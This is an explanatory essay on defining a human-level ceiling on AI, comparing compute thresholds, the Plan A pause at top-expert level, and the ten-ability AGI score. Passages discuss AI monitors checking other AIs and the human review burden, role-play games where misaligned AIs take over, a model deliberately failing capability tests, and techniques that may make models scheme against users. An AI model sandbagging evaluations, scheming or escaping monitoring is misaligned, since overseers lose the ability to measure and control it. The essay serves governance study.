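# How to define a human-level ceiling on AI when AI abilities are uneven

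## What a human-level ceiling is and what it must measure

A human-level ceiling on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that forbids AI systems much more capable than people. Most supporters want it to be temporary, while researchers work out how to make stronger systems safe. Lawmakers could define the limit by inputs, such as the amount of computing that goes into a system, or by abilities, such as what the system can do in a test. Either way, they need a limit that an inspector can check. A limit based on human ability is hard to set because AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people. The same program may match champions at mathematics but bungle a simple step in a longer job.

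### Why stop near human level

The case for stopping at this point, rather than earlier or later, depends on what AI could do to help make AI safe. Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (March 2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. In the safety loop, people use AI labor to build systems they can trust, judge how risky a new system is, and hold back development when necessary. If AI labor drives capabilities while safety research is still limited by the pace of human researchers, Carlsmith expects systems that nobody can control, unless the world holds back development for a long time.

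Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the zone in which the best AI systems can radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given the defences people have put in place. If the world can sustain only limited restraint, it is best used in this zone. Pausing earlier would give researchers more time but with weaker AI help, and pausing later would leave them working alongside systems already in a position to take over.

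That definition doesn't mention human ability. The lower edge of the zone depends on what safety research needs and the upper edge on how good the defences are, so better cybersecurity or monitoring can widen the zone. Carlsmith adds that different jobs may have different zones. AI might help governments coordinate well before it can do research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Anyone who proposes a ceiling at "human level" is using it as a stand-in for the zone and betting that the two roughly coincide. Plan A is one such proposal. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would pause at "top-expert-dominating AI" in the mid-2030s. Developers also foresee halts, though they don't name a level. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and other AI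 projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

Some people doubt that the zone is worth aiming for. Carlsmith concedes that it may be short or may not exist, and that restraint may be less like a limited supply than like a skill that improves with early practice. He also describes a view, roughly that of the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as he understands it, that AI labor will be unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment.

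*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues against waiting until AI reaches human level to pause. Dickens writes that people who want to wait believe AI is not catastrophically dangerous before human level and that human-level AI will help with safety research. He replies that AI at that level is worth so much money that stopping becomes harder. A system that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, since capability gains are easier to measure. He grants that job losses could be a large factor on the other side, because they may turn the public against AI and create the political will to stop. AI's ability to do research also matters for where to set the ceiling, because a ceiling near human level has to hold even when anyone tempted to break it has cheap expert help and a secret project may need only one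 person with a good model.

### Which humans, and at which abilities

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Definitions differ in which tasks they count and which humans they compare AI with. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dickens calls an AI human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, has "most cognitive tasks" instead.

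Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, doubts that the phrase "human level" can be made usable. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks which humans and which capabilities it refers to. People differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, so there is no single level to match. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and abilities that occur together in people may occur separately in machines. Aguirre therefore uses grades of general-purpose AI.

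| Definition | Compared with whom | Over which tasks | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AGI | "humans" | most economically valuable work | better |
| Dickens, human-level | skilled humans | most jobs | as well or better |
| Aguirre, human-competitive | average people or typical professionals | a broad range | about as well |
| Aguirre, expert-competitive | experts | most tasks | about as well |
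| Aguirre, "full" AGI | top experts | essentially all cognitive tasks | as well or better |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significantly better |
| Hardin, superintelligence | all humans | most cognitive tasks | better |

Whether a definition says "most" or "essentially all" can change which systems count as superintelligent. Suppose a system beats every living person at seven cognitive tasks in ten and performs like a beginner at the other three. It is superintelligent by the press release's definition, but not by the definition in the statement that the press release announced. Under Dickens's definition it may not even be human-level, because most jobs mix tasks and a worker who fails at a third of the job cannot hold it.

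The grades do not settle where to set the ceiling. In March 2025 Aguirre already counted o1 and Claude 3.5, two commercial models of the time, as human-competitive, so a ceiling at that grade would have come too late. At the other extreme, "full" AGI exceeds any one person, since no one is a top expert at everything. Aguirre compares it to a large collection of experts combined. Some definitions do not measure ability at all. Aguirre mentions leaked documents that reportedly define AGI, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less weight on AGI than the company's charter did.

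Researchers call an AI system's capability profile jagged, or uneven, when the system is far below people at some tasks and far above them at others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, gives examples from evidence available before December 2025. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a gold-medal score, but simple errors could still derail AI systems partway through longer projects. The experts conclude that this variability makes it difficult to assess such systems with a single metric. *A Definition of AGI*, one attempt to measure the unevenness, scores ten abilities separately against those of an educated adult.

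### How developers build and run these systems

Defining a ceiling by the inputs to an AI system requires a few terms. The core of a modern AI system is a model, a neural network made of billions or trillions of numbers that developers adjust until the network does well at a training task. In the first stage, pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In the next stage, post-training, they refine the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

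Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of operations across pre-training and post-training, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a computer works. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Each increase of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, also called an order of magnitude.

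What should count toward the total is disputed. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows, usually took about 1% as much compute, and developers repeat it so often that constant re-measurement would be a burden. The AI Act counts both. The argument for counting only pre-training has weakened since 2024. Reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have both become relatively more important, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

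Running a finished model is called inference. A model can use more compute during inference by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers, or by trying many times, which often improves its results on hard problems. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model probably used 10^21 to 10^22 operations on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds each. The A100 above would need between five weeks and a year to do that many operations.

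Developers also build scaffolds, software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. In a simple scaffold, one copy of a model proposes several solutions to a problem, another checks them, and another writes up the answer. Copies can also work independently in parallel, as many as the available chips allow. Aguirre compares AIs with people and notes that an AI does not tire, that its owner can speed it up by adding computing power, and that every copy has whatever expertise the original has acquired. Ten thousand copies, each working at ten times human speed, would do a hundred thousand person-years of work in a year, even though no single copy would be above human level.

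### Where a line could go

The most familiar kind of ceiling limits the computation used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give numerical limits. Their thresholds for an outright ban differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement to 10^27, though the proposals have broadly the same aim. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

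A ceiling could also limit running speed, measured in FLOP/s, and two of the four proposals include such a limit as a ban. This affects how fast a finished model runs and how many copies run at once, which a training limit leaves open.

Other ceilings concern what a system can do. A regulator could set a maximum score on a broad battery of tests of general ability. Or it could limit how long a system can work without supervision before it fails, expressed as the time a skilled person would need for the same task. This second approach measures how much the system gets done alone rather than how clever it is at any one thing.

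The last option is to ignore general ability and set the ceiling at specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into defended computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers already act on thresholds of this kind. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* argues more generally that a system's effects and dangerous capabilities are what matter for public safety, and that a system can have these without being fully general or resembling a human mind.

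### Four tests for any line

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a measure by listing features that make it useful to regulators, and several of those features also apply to a ceiling. But they want compute to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer study, and they hold that cruder measures should carry lighter consequences. A ceiling is about the heaviest consequence there is, so it needs a better measure than a filter does.

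It should be possible to apply the ceiling before a system exists. If a test can only be run on a finished model, then by the time the model fails, someone already has the forbidden system and can copy it, leak it or have it stolen. Developers can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and they have to anyway, given what a training run costs. This makes compute much easier to know beforehand than ability.

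The ceiling should track danger. In Heim and Koessler's account, compute predicts a model's loss (its error score in training), loss predicts abilities, and abilities predict risk, but each prediction is imprecise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also places compute further from risk than capabilities are. The measures closest to danger tend to be the ones that nobody can take early. A ceiling can also stop tracking danger after lawmakers set it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As *Concepts in advanced AI governance* recounts, ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. An AI ceiling faces the same problem because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

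A human-level ceiling should be hard to evade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could put them into space without completing an orbit. For AI, *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways a developer can get leading capabilities from a model below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand an existing one, or spend more on inference. Heim and Koessler distinguish evasion from ordinary progress. Training with less compute, using the same methods, produces a weaker model, which defeats the purpose of evading the limit, but a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark while leaving it about as capable as before. Companies that rent out computing power can also verify how much a customer used without seeing the model.

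The ceiling should also allow harmless narrow tools. Programs have played chess better than any person for decades, and a ban on all superhuman ability would outlaw them and pocket calculators. A compute limit exempts most small projects because they can't afford enough computing to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and for 10^26 about $70 million. But they also warn that some high-compute models may pose little risk, and a compute limit alone does not distinguish a large model for medical research from a large general-purpose model.

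## AI 2040: Plan A, a pause at the level of the best human experts

Plan A, which would pause AI at the level of the best human experts, shows what a human-level ceiling might look like inside a working treaty. It comes from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story released in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they think people can delay it until the world is ready.

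### A ceiling that rises and then stops

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). From the early 2030s, the existing AI companies train stronger models in monitored data centres under a "moving capabilities ceiling", which the United States and China raise at the same time and rate. The two countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s.

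Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, explains the stopping point in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. AI advances slowly over several years and then halts completely when it is as good as the top human experts "but not substantially better". At full speed, the world would have reached this level in 2030. The halt limits only ability, so companies can keep making copies. The pause has no fixed end date and can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved.

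Kokotajlo, like Carlsmith, speaks of a sweet spot, and he thinks AI at this level is in it because the methods needed to control it are not too hard to invent. Under those methods, several AIs from different companies monitor each AI at work, while other teams try to break the monitoring so that engineers can strengthen it. His reason for stopping at human level in particular is that when an AI does a task a human expert could do, the expert can look at the result and say what the right behaviour would have been. Nobody can do this for work above that level. This ties the ceiling to whether people can still check an AI's work, which matters for safety.

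A ceiling can also be too low. The group has run about ten role-playing exercises that start from a Plan A agreement. In one, the players cut the computing available for AI development but could not see how the rest was being used. Few people could work with the AIs, the AIs could not do alignment research, and after several years little had improved. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening roughly twice. Games with invented rules are weak evidence, but these illustrate Carlsmith's point that an early pause leaves researchers with weaker AI help.

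### A minimum in place of a maximum

In the interview, Kokotajlo asks listeners to imagine an AI "exactly as good as a top human expert at basically every profession". His group, the AI Futures Project, had already written a more careful definition for its forecasting tool, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). That definition requires a top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, to be "at least as good as" the leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

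The test for a TED-AI is a thought experiment in which the system is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of those jobs using half of the country's AI computing power.

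"At least as good" sets a minimum, which suits a forecaster who wants to know when AI first reaches a level. But a superintelligence would also meet it, so a ceiling needs a maximum. The nearest thing to one is "not substantially better", which Kokotajlo doesn't quantify. The computing requirement is also a minimum. It excludes a system that needs so much computing power that only a few copies can run, but it sets no upper limit on the number of copies.

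Uneven abilities make the problem worse. Kokotajlo's version describes a system that matches the experts in every subject without beating them in any. Nobody is likely to build such a system, because AI abilities improve at different rates. A system becomes a TED-AI when it catches up with the experts in its last weak subject, and by then it may be far better than them in its strong ones.

Suppose a model can do 90% of remote jobs, fails at the other 10% because it is poor at long negotiations, and does AI research better than anyone alive. It misses the 95% mark, so a ceiling just above TED-AI would permit it. A developer could deliberately build such a model by neglecting its weak areas. A stricter ceiling could ban any system that is substantially better than the experts at even one task, but that would ban a chess program as well as this model. The scenario partly closes the gap with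 another rule that models for public release should be bad at AI research.

The forecasting model defines superintelligence numerically, as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group measures these leads in standard deviations, a unit of how far someone is from the middle of a population. If ability in a job is normally distributed and the best person is the best of about 740, that person is three standard deviations above the median. Superintelligence would then have to be six above that person, or nine above the median, a level that about one person in nine billion billion would reach.

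With a test calibrated on real people, testers could establish that a system beats everyone who has ever taken it, but they could not determine by how much from human scores. An inspector needs to know that margin to enforce the "not substantially better" limit.

### Two months from the ceiling to superintelligence

In the default path of AI 2040: Plan A, where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives only two months after TED-AI. The paper cites this figure in explaining why companies should not publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of the best models. A secret project that obtained a model at the ceiling could reach superintelligence quickly.

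The same figure shows how precise the ceiling has to be. By the group's definitions, AI ability rises in those two months by twice the difference between a median professional and the best one, or by the full difference each month if the pace is even. If inspectors took a month to test a model, the developer would have a much more capable one by the time they published the results. The definition's test allows three months of preparation, which is longer than the interval the inspectors would be trying to detect.

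Plan A is meant to prevent progress at that pace. With its limits on research in force, the same progress might take years, and a slow test might be good enough. But the ceiling then depends on those limits. If a developer evades them, the inspectors' margin for error shrinks from years to weeks.

The two months are also only one possible outcome, and the timing is very uncertain. In the December 2025 model, some simulations went from full automation of AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration died down until more computing power arrived. Much depends on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When research taste was the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research took 20% longer than the last under the model's median settings, but in 38% of simulations the doublings sped up. A government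 setting a ceiling could not know in advance how fast the transition would be, so it would have to plan for the narrow gap.

### A billion experts at a hundred times human speed

Even if inspectors could place the ceiling exactly and every system stayed below it, that would not keep AI as a whole at human level, because systems that each comply could still be very fast and numerous. Kokotajlo says a few years might be enough to solve alignment if the AIs are honest human-level researchers, "thinking at 100x speed and there's a billion of them".

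UNESCO's 2021 science report counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. A billion AIs working at a hundred times human speed would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in one year, about 11,000 times as much as all those people. The table shows how much the total amount of work can change while the ability of each system stays the same.

| Copies | Speed relative to a person | Researcher-years per calendar year | Compared with the world's researchers |
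|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1× | 1 million | about a tenth |
| 1 million | 100× | 100 million | about 11 times |
| 1 billion | 1× | 1 billion | about 110 times |
| 1 billion | 100× | 100 billion | about 11,000 times |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these possibilities in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees. Plan A's ceiling on each system rules out quality superintelligence but permits the other two, and the bottom row of the table has both.

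The number of AI copies would keep growing through the pause. Kokotajlo expects it to double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can produce chips. In the scenario, governments find the resulting growth destabilising and cap computing power and robots to hold it to about one doubling a year. Even at that rate, a billion AIs would become 32 billion in five years. The cap acts as a second ceiling, on the number of AIs, though governments adopt it to keep growth stable. Aguirre's proposed limit on running speed would more directly address the gap left by a ceiling on ability.

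The figure of 11,000 overstates how much faster research would go, partly because some work cannot be split up. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that can run in parallel, so the rest limits how fast the whole job can be done. Research also involves waiting for experiments, and more copies or faster thinking would not make a cell culture grow sooner.

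Suppose a project would take a human team ten years, with seven spent on work that any number of people could share, two on reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, and one on waiting for experiments. A billion copies of an AI would reduce the seven years to almost nothing. Running at a hundred times human speed, they would finish the two years of reasoning in about a week. The experiments would still take a year, so the whole project would take a year and a week, roughly ten times faster than the human team.

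The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb for the first of these limits. In its model, having a hundred times as many coders speeds up coding about as much as making each coder ten times faster, so the speed-up grows with the square root of the number of coders. If the same held for research in general, having 110 times as many researchers would speed up research about tenfold. Multiplied by the hundredfold thinking speed, that gives roughly a thousand years of the world's research in a year, ignoring delays from waiting for experiments.

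In AI research, the experiments are mostly training runs, and the modellers expect a shortage of computing power for these runs to become the main constraint. They expect that a project with vast amounts of labour can partly avoid this constraint by moving to questions that need more thinking and fewer experiments. The delays therefore differ by field. Drug trials would still take years, while mathematics, software and the search for weaknesses in computer systems could go much faster. These faster fields include some of the work that worries safety researchers most.

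Human oversight does not speed up either. Kokotajlo similarly expects society to change more slowly than the AIs' speed would suggest, because people still think at their usual pace. Under the ceiling, this makes the AIs hard to check. In Astral Codex Ten's account, AIs from other companies and countries watch each system and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. If each of the billion AIs caused one such alert per year of its own working time, people would receive 100 billion alerts in a calendar year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about eight million people working full-time, nearly as many as there are researchers. AI monitors could filter out most of the alerts, but the plan would then rely more on AI judgement and less on the human judgement that made this level attractive.

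Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. A large population of fast, expert-level AIs could therefore design the smarter system that the ceiling forbids. Whether they do depends on which research the treaty allows, and critics have found that part of Plan A the least developed.

### Who decides what is allowed

Plan A has no single world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing, because companies must publish their research methods. Astral Codex Ten describes the remaining countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". This arrangement leaves open who would declare that AI had reached the level of the top experts, and what would happen if the United States and China disagreed.

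The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses this gap. It argues that the scenario describes in detail how governments would monitor each other's computing, but says almost nothing about how they would decide what to permit. The essay quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning. Continual learning would let an AI learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Research is public in the scenario, so companies and nonprofits everywhere soon notice the results.

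Continual learning would be very lucrative, but it would undermine safety cases. These are developers' arguments that a model is safe to release, and they depend on studying the model before release. Chinese regulators think work on continual learning is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, countries in the scenario ban what most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

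A model that keeps learning at work is a hard case for any ceiling on ability. Inspectors could test it, find it level with the top experts and approve it, and it could then pass the limit months later without a training run for anyone to inspect. The two governments would have to decide whether to ban this kind of learning because of what it might lead to, while every existing model was still below the limit.

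The critic objects that a treaty should leave less room for this kind of confrontation. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. The critic also doubts that a procedure could easily be added later, since one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. If only those two countries decide, they have no way to break a tie, and if other countries vote too, one of the two has to accept that it may lose.

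Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he and his coauthors had debated how much structure to impose and thought they had struck the right balance. He said they would gladly adopt an institution that would work better than power politics if someone proposed one. He also argued that public research and case-by-case bargaining are together already a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that leaders would hesitate to sign something so loose. The critic added that radar can show that a country has launched missiles, whereas the warning of dangerous AI would come from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing.

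Kokotajlo defends Plan A by comparing it with having no agreement, and on that comparison he may well be right. But his defence doesn't give inspectors a test for whether a model has passed expert level, so two governments that both sincerely want to stop there could still disagree about a particular model. Publishing the research lets everyone see the evidence, but it doesn't define expert level.

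A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how such a disagreement might go if it never became dramatic enough to involve presidents. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. Academics begin to feel that the model is also smarter, though standard benchmarks do not show it, and they suspect the paper leaves things out. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it begins talks with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, a report suggests that the technique may make models more likely to scheme against their users, and the regulator takes another month to bring this to the President.

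The commenter thinks such bureaucracy would at most halve the pace of research and would favour the companies most willing to bend the rules. On the default path, the delays in the story would use up all the time between the ceiling and superintelligence. The commenter would prefer governments to control chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines, because officials can find and count these physical objects.

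## A Definition of AGI: ten abilities scored against an educated adult

Plan A has no practical test for whether a model has reached the level of the top experts. The most detailed published test of human-level ability uses a lower standard. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score models against this standard from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. They wanted to measure progress and did not propose a legal limit, but a legislator could write a percentage into a ceiling.

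### Borrowing from human intelligence tests

The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of test results. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and took each group as evidence of an underlying ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises one standard version, which lists 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones.

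Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch and bodily movement, merged two kinds of knowledge, and split long-term memory into storing and retrieving. This gave them ten abilities worth 10% each. The equal weights reflect their warning that a model's result on a reasoning test may not predict its results on other mental tests as well as a person's does. An inspector would therefore have to test all of a model's abilities, rather than test a few and estimate the rest as a psychologist can with a person.

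| Ability | One of the tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top mark in two of three science exams | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve over 90% of a set of competition algebra problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Beat 90% of people at pattern puzzles | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2% | 4% |
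| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Make up facts in fewer than 5% of answers | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Read over 80% of clock faces correctly | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech as accurately as a person | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Close browser tabs as fast as an average educated adult | 3% | 3% |
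| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability has several parts, most of them worth one to four points. To test memory storage, a tester might give the model a 3,000-word story, followed by 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask about the plot in a new session. Both models scored zero on all such tests. Part of the reasoning score comes from Raven's matrices, puzzles where the model has to find the missing piece of a pattern. A model gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one point between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two points above that. It takes the test once in words and once in pictures.

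The standard for an "educated adult" varies between tests. The speed tests require only average performance, while the science questions require top marks in Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of high school. Those marks often put a student in the top fifth of test-takers. A model also earns a point for generating short videos, which no unaided adult can do. Hardly anyone would score 100%, so a ceiling just below that would be well above the level of a typical educated adult.

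### No published score since GPT-5

When the paper came out in October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Nobody appears to have published a score that would test this prediction. In August 2026 their website for the definition still gave only the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, used the 2025 scores.

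The score is slow to update partly because people have to do the scoring. "A Definition of AGI" describes tasks, gives examples and names some existing benchmarks, and testers then judge whether a model can do each task. This helps the definition outlast any one benchmark, but the authors accept that testers may reach different totals. Their own total for GPT-5 was 58% in the first version of the paper and is now 57%. A difference that small hardly matters to researchers, but it would matter to a company whose model was one point over a legal limit.

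Testers also need a finished model, so the score cannot stop anyone from building a forbidden one. And a ceiling would make developers want a low score. The paper warns that companies sometimes inflate their results by training on similar questions, and it recommends rephrasing the questions to catch this. Rephrasing does not expose a model that fails on purpose.

### Uneven abilities in late 2026

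AI has improved most visibly in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, leading models struggled with arithmetic three years ago and came close to the best high-school competitors last year. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the decades-old Erdős unit distance conjecture. That August OpenAI announced results on ten more open problems. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its commercial rates.

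Other abilities lag behind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests the use of a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are weaker evidence of uneven ability than they seem, because the tests differ in difficulty and a skilled person might also do worse on the second and third.

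Memory is a clearer weakness. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can invent its own notation to deal with an unfamiliar task, but it discards the notation and cannot build on it in the next task. The same article describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved time off too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. This is a single anecdote, but a mathematics test would not predict this kind of failure.

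A weakness can also disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games with no instructions, whose goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in spring 2026. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored up to 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. At low reasoning effort, the same change in software raised its score from 17.5% to 98%.

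An inspector would have to decide which of these figures counts. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. A model that forgets everything can carry a long record of past work in its working memory, and one that gets facts wrong can look them up. The score's memory tests therefore exclude outside tools such as internet search. Excluding tools makes sense for measuring which abilities a model has, but a ceiling has to account for what people can do with the model, including through workarounds.

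### A score that stops at human level

GPT-5 already scored the full 10% for mathematics in 2025. The hardest material in that part of the score is undergraduate calculus and probability, along with competition problems for schoolchildren, so a model that settles decades-old conjectures would score no higher. The other abilities have similar limits. A model that excels in two sciences gets no more for mastering a third, because "A Definition of AGI" tests for "appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject". A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets the same point as one that reads at a person's speed.

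These limits suit the purpose of "A Definition of AGI", which is to test whether AI still lacks any ability it needs to match a person. Surplus ability in mathematics does not make up for a gap in memory. But a ceiling has to limit surplus ability, and the AGI score sets a minimum, as does the definition of expert-level AI behind Plan A.

Removing the limits would not be enough, because the result would also depend on how a regulator combined the ten scores. Suppose testers scored each ability without a maximum and set an educated adult's score at 100. An imaginary model scores 300 in mathematics, 150 in knowledge, 120 in reading and writing, 100 in reasoning, 60 in hearing, 50 in working memory, 50 in memory retrieval, 40 in vision, 30 in speed and 0 in memory storage. The table compares this model with a version ten times better at mathematics, a system slightly above the adult at everything,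 and a calculator that has only speed. The ceiling bans any system with a combined score above 100.

| System | Average | Average, with each ability capped at 100 | Weakest ability | Strongest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model | 90 | 63 | 0 | 300 |
| Same model, 3,000 in mathematics | 360 | 63 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 105 in all ten abilities | 105 | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Calculator, 500 in speed only | 50 | 10 | 0 | 500 |

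The capped average works like the published AGI score. It can never exceed 100, so a regulator would have to set the ceiling lower, perhaps at 80. A system could have unlimited strength in eight abilities as long as it had none in the other two. Without the cap, the model with 3,000 in mathematics would exceed the ceiling, but a developer could trade one ability for another. The imaginary model is 100 points below the permitted total of 1,000. Removing its vision and hearing would lower its total by another 100 points, so its developer could raise mathematics from 300 to 500 without exceeding the limit.

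A rule based on the weakest ability is even easier to satisfy. Both versions of the imaginary model pass because they can't form new memories, but the system that is 5% better than an adult at everything fails. GPT-5 would also pass, because its lowest published score is zero.

Both versions of the imaginary model break a rule based on the strongest ability, but chess programs and calculators broke that rule long ago. Even within the ten abilities, GPT-4 had full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic speed in 2023.

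A regulator could combine two of the rules and ban only systems that are both broad and far better than people at something. If the law banned systems with a capped average above 50 and at least one ability above 200, both versions of the imaginary model would be illegal, and the calculator and the all-rounder would be legal. Aguirre's proposal also uses a combination of criteria (autonomy, generality and intelligence). A combined rule fits the purpose of a ceiling better than any single number from the table, but inspectors would need a way to measure scores as high as 200.

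### Measuring breadth and height separately

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers, had already separated how many tasks a system can do from how well it does each, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was narrow but strong, while the early language model GPT-2 was perhaps general but weak. The paper defines levels of performance by comparing systems with skilled adults. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, but it may be far better on some. A ceiling at "Competent AGI" would therefore leave a system's strongest abilities uncapped, as would a ceiling based on the AGI score.

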